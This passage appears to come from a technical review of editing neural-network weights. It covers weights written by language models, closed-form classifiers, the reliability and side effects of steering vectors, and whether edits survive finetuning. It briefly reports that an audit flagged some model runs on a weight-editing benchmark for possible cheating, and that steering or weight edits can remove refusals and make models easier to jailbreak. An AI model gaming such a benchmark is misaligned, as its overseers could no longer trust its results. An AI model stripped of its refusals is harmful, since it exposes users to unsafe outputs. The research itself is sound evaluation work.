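Two further experiments by Li and colleagues come closest to adding an ability, because the existing network contains little to build on. In one, a small Transformer could perform eight operations on sequences of symbols, and the task was to add a ninth, which replaces each symbol according to a table. Opus's program installed the new operation with 100% accuracy on short sequences and 92.8% on longer ones. But it did this by writing a lookup table beside the old operations, and accuracy was only 6% when a command combined the new operation with an old one. Finetuning on examples generated from the same table reached 100% on all three tests and lowered accuracy on the old operations by 0.2 points.

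In the other experiment, a classifier had to learn five new kinds of picture from five examples each. Its features did not separate these classes well from the old ones. The program reached 17.2% on the new classes, less than the 21.7% from using the average features of the examples as each new class's weights. Each experiment had only one session, so the exact numbers may not replicate. Both results still fit the earlier pattern, in which the programs connect existing parts well but have not yet built good new ones.

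### Computing a classifier on a frozen model

If a model already has the right features, a developer may not need to edit it at all and can instead calculate a new output layer, or head. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, did this with RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer text model trained to fill in missing words. They left its weights unchanged and built classifiers for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive:

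1. Claude writes templates that put each text in a sentence with a blank, for example by adding "It was" and a blank after a film review.
2. RoBERTa processes the plain text and eight templated versions. The method records two vectors for each version at each of the top 12 layers, which gives $9 \times 2 \times 12 = 216$ vectors per text.
3. Formulas compute 113 candidate heads from these vectors and the labels. Some also use the probabilities RoBERTa gives to words that stand for the classes, averaged over 16 templates.
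4. The method scores each head on labelled texts left out when fitting it, then uses the best head or an average of several good ones.

One type of head is linear discriminant analysis, which for two classes uses the direction

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average vectors of the classes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within them. It is a difference in means that gives less weight to noisy features, much as ROME adjusts its key. If the averages differ by $(2, 2)$ but the second feature has four times the variance of the first, then $w = (2, 0.5)$. A few hundred texts can't determine a covariance matrix with a million entries, so the method shrinks $\Sigma$ towards a simpler matrix.

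The table compares this method with three kinds of gradient training. Prompt-based finetuning trains all the weights while the model fills in one of the same templates. A positive number means that the closed-form classifier was more accurate, in percentage points:

| Datasets | Training labels | Against full finetuning | Against LoRA | Against prompt-based finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 used in development | 16 per class | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.5 |
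| | 64 | +3.5 | +2.9 | −0.6 |
| | 128 | +1.7 | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| | 512 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| | 2,048 (10 datasets) | +0.3 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| | 8,192 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| 6 held out | 16 per class | +2.4 | +2.5 | −1.4 |
| | 512 | +0.5 | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| | 8,192 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −1.3 |

The held-out rows are more reliable, because Uddin and colleagues made some design decisions after seeing test results on the other eleven datasets. But with only six datasets, the average differences from full finetuning and LoRA are too uncertain to show which is better. Prompt-based finetuning is the strongest method overall, and its lead on new tasks with 8,192 labels is clear.

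The closed-form method doesn't save computing time either. Fitting one task with 512 labels took 8.9 minutes, compared with about 2 minutes for a finetuning run, and the method runs RoBERTa 17 times for every text it classifies. But it is more dependable, since none of its 329 runs collapsed into always giving the same answer, while 20 of 264 LoRA runs did.

RoBERTa's weights evidently contain most of what these tasks need. On the development datasets, even an ordinary linear classifier trained on many of the same vectors came within about a point of full finetuning. Uddin and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap to prompt-based finetuning comes from changes to the model's internal features. They also tried editing RoBERTa's MLP weights in closed form and amplifying some of its attention heads, but neither helped.

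### Networks written from zero

Some experiments start without a trained network. Besides repairing Qwen, Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write a network that plays a simple version of the video game Breakout. Astra wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without tools. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated this at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Their three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, against 517 in the original. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that Goworek, Hickey and colleagues had invented, so it wasn't recalling a network from its training data.

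Astra writes a program in the form of weights. The original Breakout network has only 815 nonzero weights, and some of its units work as on/off switches. The network tracks the ball, predicts where it will land and moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate the network back into Python without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested.

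Recognising handwritten digits has no such program, and there the written networks did much worse:

| Digit classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written by Astra, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Same network design, trained | 96.7% |

Astra recovered 46% of the gain from training, measured from a starting point of 10% for guessing. Part of the gap reflects missing data, because Astra saw no images while the other two methods used the training set. But a developer who wants a digit classifier will normally have images, and averaging them is easier and more accurate. Goworek and colleagues did the work in three days and tested only one task of this kind.

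Knowledge that one can state in sentences is easier to write down. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, language models wrote systems that answer four-option multiple-choice science questions. The best system stored facts in the rows of a sparse table and scored 54.4%, compared with 32.7% for the best small network trained from scratch on 3,358 questions. When Opus 5.5 had to write weights for a small Transformer, the Transformer scored only 36.1%. A pretrained Qwen3.5-0.8B finetuned on the questions scored 82.1%, so for this task finetuning an existing model is still far better than writing a new one.

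### Ordinary training destroys a written player

Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested written networks on 20 games that had never been published. The language models could read each game's source code but not the levels used for the final test. The results for Astra, after feedback on its first attempts, were:

| Player | Unseen levels solved |
|---|---|
| Python program | 100% |
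| Network of Astra's own design | 90% |
| Weights written into a fixed network of 57,289 weights | 56% |
| Same fixed network, trained on the levels shown to Astra | at most 11% |
| Same fixed network, also trained on the test levels | 90% |

The last row shows that the fixed network could have played most of these levels if Astra had found suitable weights, though it is not a fair test of learning. Comparing the 11% with the result of writing the weights is also unfair, because training used only the levels, whereas Astra had the rules.

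Lehmann tried to improve rough, directly written networks for six of the games by training them with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. By the first checkpoint, success on unseen levels had fallen from 51% to 4%. A random change of the same size did about as much damage, so the drop wasn't simply due to PPO learning the wrong thing. Random noise one ten-millionth of the typical weight size cut success to 31%, mostly because it disturbed weights that had to be exactly zero. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol could write weights that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise, but PPO's first update to those weights was also 10 to 100 times larger and still removed most of their success.

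WeightCode's edits to trained networks don't seem to have this problem. When Li and colleagues used gradient descent to further train the weights that the noise program had changed, the net gain rose slightly, from 31.8 to 33.4 points. Training the same weights from their original values gained only 3.6 points. The program's edits had provided a good starting point that gradient descent didn't reach from the same examples.

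### Blocked abilities and missing ones

Before trying an edit, a developer would like to know whether the model lacks the ability or merely fails to use it. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested language models on this and four other kinds of weight-editing task. Their score for one task is

$$S = G \cdot e^{-2.23D}\,(1 - 0.1u)(1 - 0.1c)$$

where $G$ is the share of the possible gain that the edit achieves, $D$ is the drop in other abilities, and $u$ and $c$ are the shares of the editing and computing budgets used. An edit that achieves 60% of the possible gain, costs 5 points elsewhere and uses half of each budget scores 0.48.

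| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what a network does | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing a network | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Telling impossible edits from difficult ones | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing a network from zero | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Sol's repair score leaves out four of the 13 tasks. Opus did no better than random guessing on impossible edits. It could not tell from the weights alone whether an ability was blocked or missing. All the scores are lower bounds, because an automatic audit gave zero to every run it flagged for possible cheating and nobody had yet reviewed those runs.

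The newest test suggests that editing skill is improving quickly. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave Astra 210 tasks on small networks. It solved all 448 cases where the supplied weights alone determined the answer. Of its 243 failures, 228 were cases where the result depended on real data it hadn't seen, such as photographs.

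One such task was to add a class covering two similar breeds to a classifier of 20 cat and dog breeds. Astra averaged the two breeds' weight rows, but this failed on all ten networks. Suppose the rows are $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, and a photograph of the first breed has features $(1, 0)$. The first breed's row gives a score of 4, but the average row, $(2, 2)$, gives 2, so the classifier would choose another class that scored 3. Taking the larger number in each position gives $(4, 4)$, which restores the score of 4. This rule worked on eight of the ten networks, and Astra found it when the task description included the fact that the features are never negative.

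Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani then gave other models 30 of the cases on which Astra had done worst. Astra had solved 13 of them, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29. Choosing cases on which Astra did badly exaggerates the difference somewhat, but the newer model's score is still high. The weaknesses that WeightBench found in slightly older models may therefore not last long. The networks in these cases are small, however, and the result is little evidence about adding a new skill to a large language model.

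### Training a network for later edits

Another way to make editing easier is to prepare the network in advance. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, noticed that language models nearly always edit an image classifier in the same way. They find the features that differ most between the pictures to be changed and the others, then strengthen the link from those features to the new class and weaken the link to the old one. As a formula, the edited last layer is

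$$W' = W_0 + \beta\,(e_t - e_y)\,d^\top$$

where $W_0$ is the layer before this step, $d$ is the direction of the difference, $\beta$ is the strength, and $e_t$ and $e_y$ select the rows of the new and old class.

Edit-ready training prepares the network for this change during training. At each step, it makes a temporary edit and measures whether new pictures of the same kind are classified correctly and whether other predictions stay the same. It then uses gradients to adjust the whole network so that such edits work better, and discards the temporary edit. This belongs with the grade two methods because the preparation requires gradients, even though the later edit does not.

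Ropinski and Kranz scored edits by the share of target pictures corrected minus the share of other pictures disturbed. Averaged over nine settings, edit-ready training raised Astra's score from 0.63 to 0.74 and Opus 5.5's from 0.60 to 0.72. It helped most where ordinary networks were hard to edit, in one case raising Opus's score from 0.33 to 0.76. An older method that rehearses gradient steps instead of direct edits did almost as well, at 0.71 and 0.68, and the difference could be due to chance. The edits lowered accuracy on the full test set by 3 to 4 points, whichever way the network had been trained.

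## Checking the edited model for damage, reliability and durability

An edit can reach its target score on average and still shift the model's behavior in the wrong direction on many individual inputs. Developers can check for this first, because it requires only the per-input scores already used to compute the average.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Suppose a developer tries two edits for bluntness on the same ten questions and records how far each answer's score moves:

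| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Edit B | +4 | +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

Both edits raise the politeness score by one point on average, so they have the same recovered fraction, but edit B makes four of the ten answers less polite. Some of those drops could be noise, because if the scores are noisy, even an edit with no effect will seem to lower about half of them. Rerunning the unedited model on the same questions shows how much the scores vary without any edit.

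Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed how common the problem is. They built difference-in-means vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets and tested them on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model and a 14-billion-weight Qwen 1.5 model. For each question they measured the model's preference for the wanted answer,

$$\text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-),$$

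at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. A negative slope means that the vector pushes that question the wrong way. On several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Some of the least steerable datasets had two separate clusters of questions, which suggests that the vector had real but opposite effects on them.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the wanted answer, yet the vector worked better on one dataset when that answer was B, and on another when it was A. Randomising the letters keeps them out of the vector, but it evidently doesn't make a model equally easy to steer towards both.

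*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared steering vectors built from differently worded prompts. Every vector moved the test samples the right way on average, but moved 29% to 43% of them the wrong way. On the six least steerable datasets, about half moved the wrong way. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found that the problem persists in newer models. It built directions for 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and a Qwen2.5 model, and 15 to 20 of the behaviours, depending on the model, failed its test of whether steering reliably changes the behaviour itself.

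A method can also work on the models its inventors chose and fail on others. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried function vectors and in-context task vectors, two ways of condensing prompt examples into a vector, on up to 36 models from 14 families. The models had between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, and the 11 tasks included antonyms, capitals and translation. The table shows how many combinations of model and task recovered a given share of the accuracy that five examples in the prompt would give:

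| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| In-context task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues counted the best result over all layers and settings. One reason for the failures is that function vectors are built on the assumption that a few attention heads carry out the task. In a 7-billion-weight Mistral model, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512.

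They also tested DoLa, which tries to make answers more factual by comparing the model's predictions at late and early layers. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama models. On a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the 7-billion-weight Llama's accuracy from 26% to 32%. Of the other nine models, only Pythia improved noticeably. The accuracy of a 72-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 44% to 39%.

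### Warning signs in the contrast data

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the contrasting examples that predict which vectors will fail, using 36 datasets and the same Llama 2 model. One is how well the pairs agree on a direction:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-,\ v\right)$$

The steering vector $v$ is the average difference between $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$, the activations for the two sides of pair $i$. Separation is how far apart the two groups of activations lie along $v$, relative to the spread within each group. When agreement and separation were higher, steering had larger effects and fewer inputs moved the wrong way.

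The matched bluntness pairs from earlier had differences $(2, 0, -1)$ and $(2, 0, 1)$, with an average of $(2, 0, 0)$ and an agreement of 0.89. If the lengths had varied four times as much, the differences would be $(2, 0, -4)$ and $(2, 0, 4)$. The average would still be $(2, 0, 0)$, but the agreement would fall to 0.45. A low value therefore suggests that the pairs differ in many ways besides the behaviour, or that no single direction describes the behaviour well.

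But high agreement doesn't prove that the vector is good. In the confounded version, both pairs had the difference $(2, 0, -4)$, so the agreement was a perfect 1 even though the vector mostly shortened answers. Agreement only reveals differences that vary from pair to pair, so a developer has to find shared confounds by reading the examples.

Braun also found that differently worded prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Tan and colleagues likewise found that success depended more on the dataset than on which of their two models they steered. Rewording the prompts is therefore unlikely to help much when a behaviour steers badly.

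More recent work supports the use of such measures. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of separation correlate with successful steering across model families, even after controlling for other likely causes. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that geometry also helps predict which sparse autoencoder entries will steer well. How often entries were active together was not a reliable guide, partly because 59 of the 75 entries were never active on its 99 test prompts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to predict, before the model finishes its answer, whether a single steering attempt will succeed. These findings are all correlations, so although they can help a developer drop unpromising behaviours early, the remaining ones still need testing.

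### Damage to other abilities

A fair test of damage needs a limit set in advance and questions that were not used to choose the steering strength. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, met both conditions when steering seven behaviours up and down in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, a total of 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect whose estimated loss on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense stayed within the limit. Raj then repeated all the measurements at that strength on new questions.

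The behaviour held up well on new questions, where the probability of the wanted answer rose by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the questions used to choose the strength. The limit on damage was harder to keep. With a limit of one percentage point, only 24 cases had any usable strength, and only 9 of those passed both tests on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed, and with five points, 43 of 56 did.

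The result for the one-point limit probably exaggerates the damage, because Raj required the lower end of the confidence interval to stay within the limit. If steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse, the net loss is zero. But the margin of error is about 1.1 points, so the edit fails. A developer enforcing a one-point limit needs more questions than this.

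Raj next tested two abilities that had not been used to choose the strengths. With the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%. With only 64 maths problems per case, the drop in accuracy was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, but the average drop was well over the limit that the edits had met on the other tests.

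Free-form answers exposed further failures. A judge model rated answers to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4, and the averages over the four models were:

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination made the models hallucinate slightly more, although the same vectors had worked on multiple-choice questions. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one answer ran on without ending, which a multiple-choice test can't detect.

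Refusal of harmful requests needs a separate test, because knowledge tests can fail to detect a loss of safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering can make models easier to jailbreak while scores on MMLU and a trivia test typically change by less than 5%.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* made the broadest survey of side effects. It varied the steering strength for each behaviour that could be steered, and a judge model scored the answers on all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. A typical side effect moved the judge's score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. These shifts were measured across the whole range of usable strengths, so a single edit at moderate strength would cause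 smaller shifts. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse.

Comparing two steering vectors is a poor way to predict whether one will affect the other's behaviour. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. It is the same in both directions, but the effects often aren't. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made answers admit more uncertainty, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. The paper's own forecast allows for this:

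$$\text{predicted effect of } i \text{ on } j = r_j \cdot (W v_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering vector for behaviour $i$. The matrix $W$, fitted on unsteered text, estimates how a change at the steered layer affects activations a few layers later, and $r_j$ is the direction a linear classifier uses to recognise behaviour $j$ at that later layer. Among the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, the forecast had the correct sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. This is accurate enough to help choose which side effects to test first.

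Damage generally grows with steering strength. In Raj's experiments, the loss on ordinary text correlated strongly (0.82) with the size of the added vector relative to the stream. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge arguments by their logic, not how believable they sound. Fluency stayed good at the best strengths, around 0.4 to 0.6, but got clearly worse from 0.8. Performance on tasks that need factual knowledge also fell sharply, because the steering suppressed the content of the text. On the English target task, steering came within 0.5 points of supervised finetuning for a Gemma model and 3.6 points for a Qwen model.

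### Side effects of steering and finetuning compared

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, put steering, finetuning and prompting through the same tests. As in *AxBench*, the aim was to make Gemma 2 models mention a given concept in answers to unrelated instructions. The table gives results for the 2-billion-weight model. Each score runs from 0 to 2 and shows the change from the unedited model, first for English prompts and then for the average of Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish:

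| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| Full finetuning (13 concepts only) | 1.17 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

A model that brings up the Golden Gate Bridge in a recipe has to stray from the recipe, so some loss of relevance is unavoidable, but the task doesn't require a loss of fluency. In English, the difference-in-means vector lost 0.83 points of fluency for every point it gained in the concept, while LoRA lost 0.03. In the other languages, the vector added the concept just as well but did more than twice as much damage.

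Unlike in *AxBench*, one model wrote both sides of every contrasting pair in response to the same instruction, so a difference in writing style can't explain the gap. The choice of layer might explain part of it, because Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 of 26 to match several trained methods, while difference-in-means vectors usually work best near the middle of a model.

Yang and colleagues also combined eleven measures of damage, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. At both model sizes, any steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage. This result held for over 99.8% of a million random weightings of the measures. Methods that trained their intervention generally did less damage for a given effect than methods that computed it. However, Perin and colleagues found that finetuning Llama to have their "evil" trait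 harmed its mathematics far more than their weight edit did.

### Survival under later finetuning

Companies that release open models expect others to finetune them, so an edit is of limited use if finetuning removes it. Glass and colleagues tested whether this happens. They wrote steering into the weights of three Llama models, Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, then finetuned all the weights of each edited model in two ways. One was supervised finetuning on 262,144 general question-and-answer examples, and the other was reinforcement learning with a reward model scoring the answers. Neither dataset was chosen to remove the edit.

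For the brevity edit, they measured the average length of answers to 300 questions that asked for a very brief summary. The table gives lengths in tokens:

| Model | Unedited | Edited | Edited, then supervised finetuning | Edited, then reinforcement learning | Unedited, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 131.3 |
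| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 121.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 30.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 | 111.6 |

They summarise each result by the share of the edit's effect that survives:

$$P = \frac{\text{unedited} - \text{edited and finetuned}}{\text{unedited} - \text{edited}}$$

After supervised finetuning, Qwen kept 29% of the effect, since $P = (30.8 - 26.8)/(30.8 - 17.1) = 0.29$. The three Llama models kept all of the effect or more ($P$ from 1.00 to 1.22), while SOLAR lost all of it ($P = -0.03$). After reinforcement learning, every model kept at least 95% of the effect.

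The last column suggests that $P$ overstates how much of the edit's effect survives, because reinforcement learning also shortened the answers of most unedited models. A stricter measure compares the edited and unedited models after the same training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference is $131.3 - 77.4 = 53.9$ tokens, or 64% of the original 84.7. The average over the five models is 0.86 by this measure, compared with 1.03 for $P$. Glass and colleagues don't report the same control for supervised finetuning, so some of the brevity that survived in the Llama models may have come from the training data.

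Glass and colleagues removed refusals in the same way. The refusals returned more consistently after supervised finetuning on data that included a few refusals, but hardly returned at all after reinforcement learning.

The weight change itself stayed almost intact. If $E$ is the edit and $U$ is the change made by later finetuning, the fraction of the edit that finetuning reverses is

$$-\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^2},$$

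where $\langle U, E\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. If the edit adds 3 to one weight and finetuning then lowers that weight by 0.02, the fraction is $0.06/9$, or 0.7%, however much the other weights change. Over all 20 runs the largest value was 0.79%, and the average was 0.09%. Even SOLAR's answers returned to full length with the brevity edit still in place.

Glass and colleagues conclude that finetuning works around the edit, but they didn't trace how. The small reversal is less surprising given that finetuning changed the weights along the steering direction by an average of only about 1.2% of their original size. Even an update aimed straight at the edit could have undone very little of it. Finding the edit still present in the weights doesn't show whether the behaviour has survived.

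They didn't test quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory, or later finetuning with LoRA. They also didn't finetune a model to be brief and then give it the same further training, so it is unknown whether an edit lasts less well than the finetuning it replaces. A steering vector applied at run time has the advantage that a developer can recompute it from the newly finetuned model.

### Repeating and combining edits

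An edit may succeed partly because of a lucky choice of examples or random seed. Yang and colleagues test the effect of the examples by building each edit from five different sets of 24, with the other random choices fixed, and measuring how much the result varies. Glass and colleagues repeated one of their finetuning runs with five seeds, and $P$ had a standard deviation of only about 0.013. Repetition is most important for edits written by a language model, because Astra's results on the Qwen repair ranged from almost no improvement to a 40-point gain and nobody ran the same budget twice.

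New prompts are a harder test than new seeds. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect went in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases and was statistically clear in 9. Vectors that had clearly worked on their own topic kept a median of 46.5% of their effect on the other topic. Tan and colleagues found a similar weakness when they added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompt. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen.

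Settings don't carry over reliably between model families. In Raj's tests, the best layers lay 35% to 52% of the way through the Llama and Mistral models, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen.

Edits that work separately can interfere with each other. The clearest case is the collapse of models after many fact edits, but behaviour edits interact too. Raj steered one behaviour and measured another for all 42 ordered pairs of seven behaviours, at seven depths in four models. The cosine similarity between the two behaviours' steering vectors weakly predicted the direction of the effect (a correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted its size (0.04). Earlier work cited in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found that making steering vectors perpendicular doesn't stop the interference. The only reliable check is to apply all the edits together and repeat the tests.

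### A checklist

1. **Individual inputs.** Count how many moved the wrong way, and compare with a rerun of the unedited model.
2. **Free-form answers.** Read a sample at the final strength and let the answers run long enough to reveal loops.
3. **Lost abilities.** Set the limit before choosing the strength. Test on new questions, and include mathematics or another ability that played no part in the choice.
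4. **Other behaviours.** Test safe refusals separately, then look for changes in length, tone and honesty.
5. **Alternatives.** Give a finetuned model and a plain prompt the same tests.
6. **Repeats.** Rebuild the edit from different examples and try reworded prompts. Start again from the first check for each new model.
7. **Combinations.** Test all the edits together in the model that people will use.
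8. **Later training.** Measure the behaviour again after any finetuning, and give an unedited copy the same training as a control.
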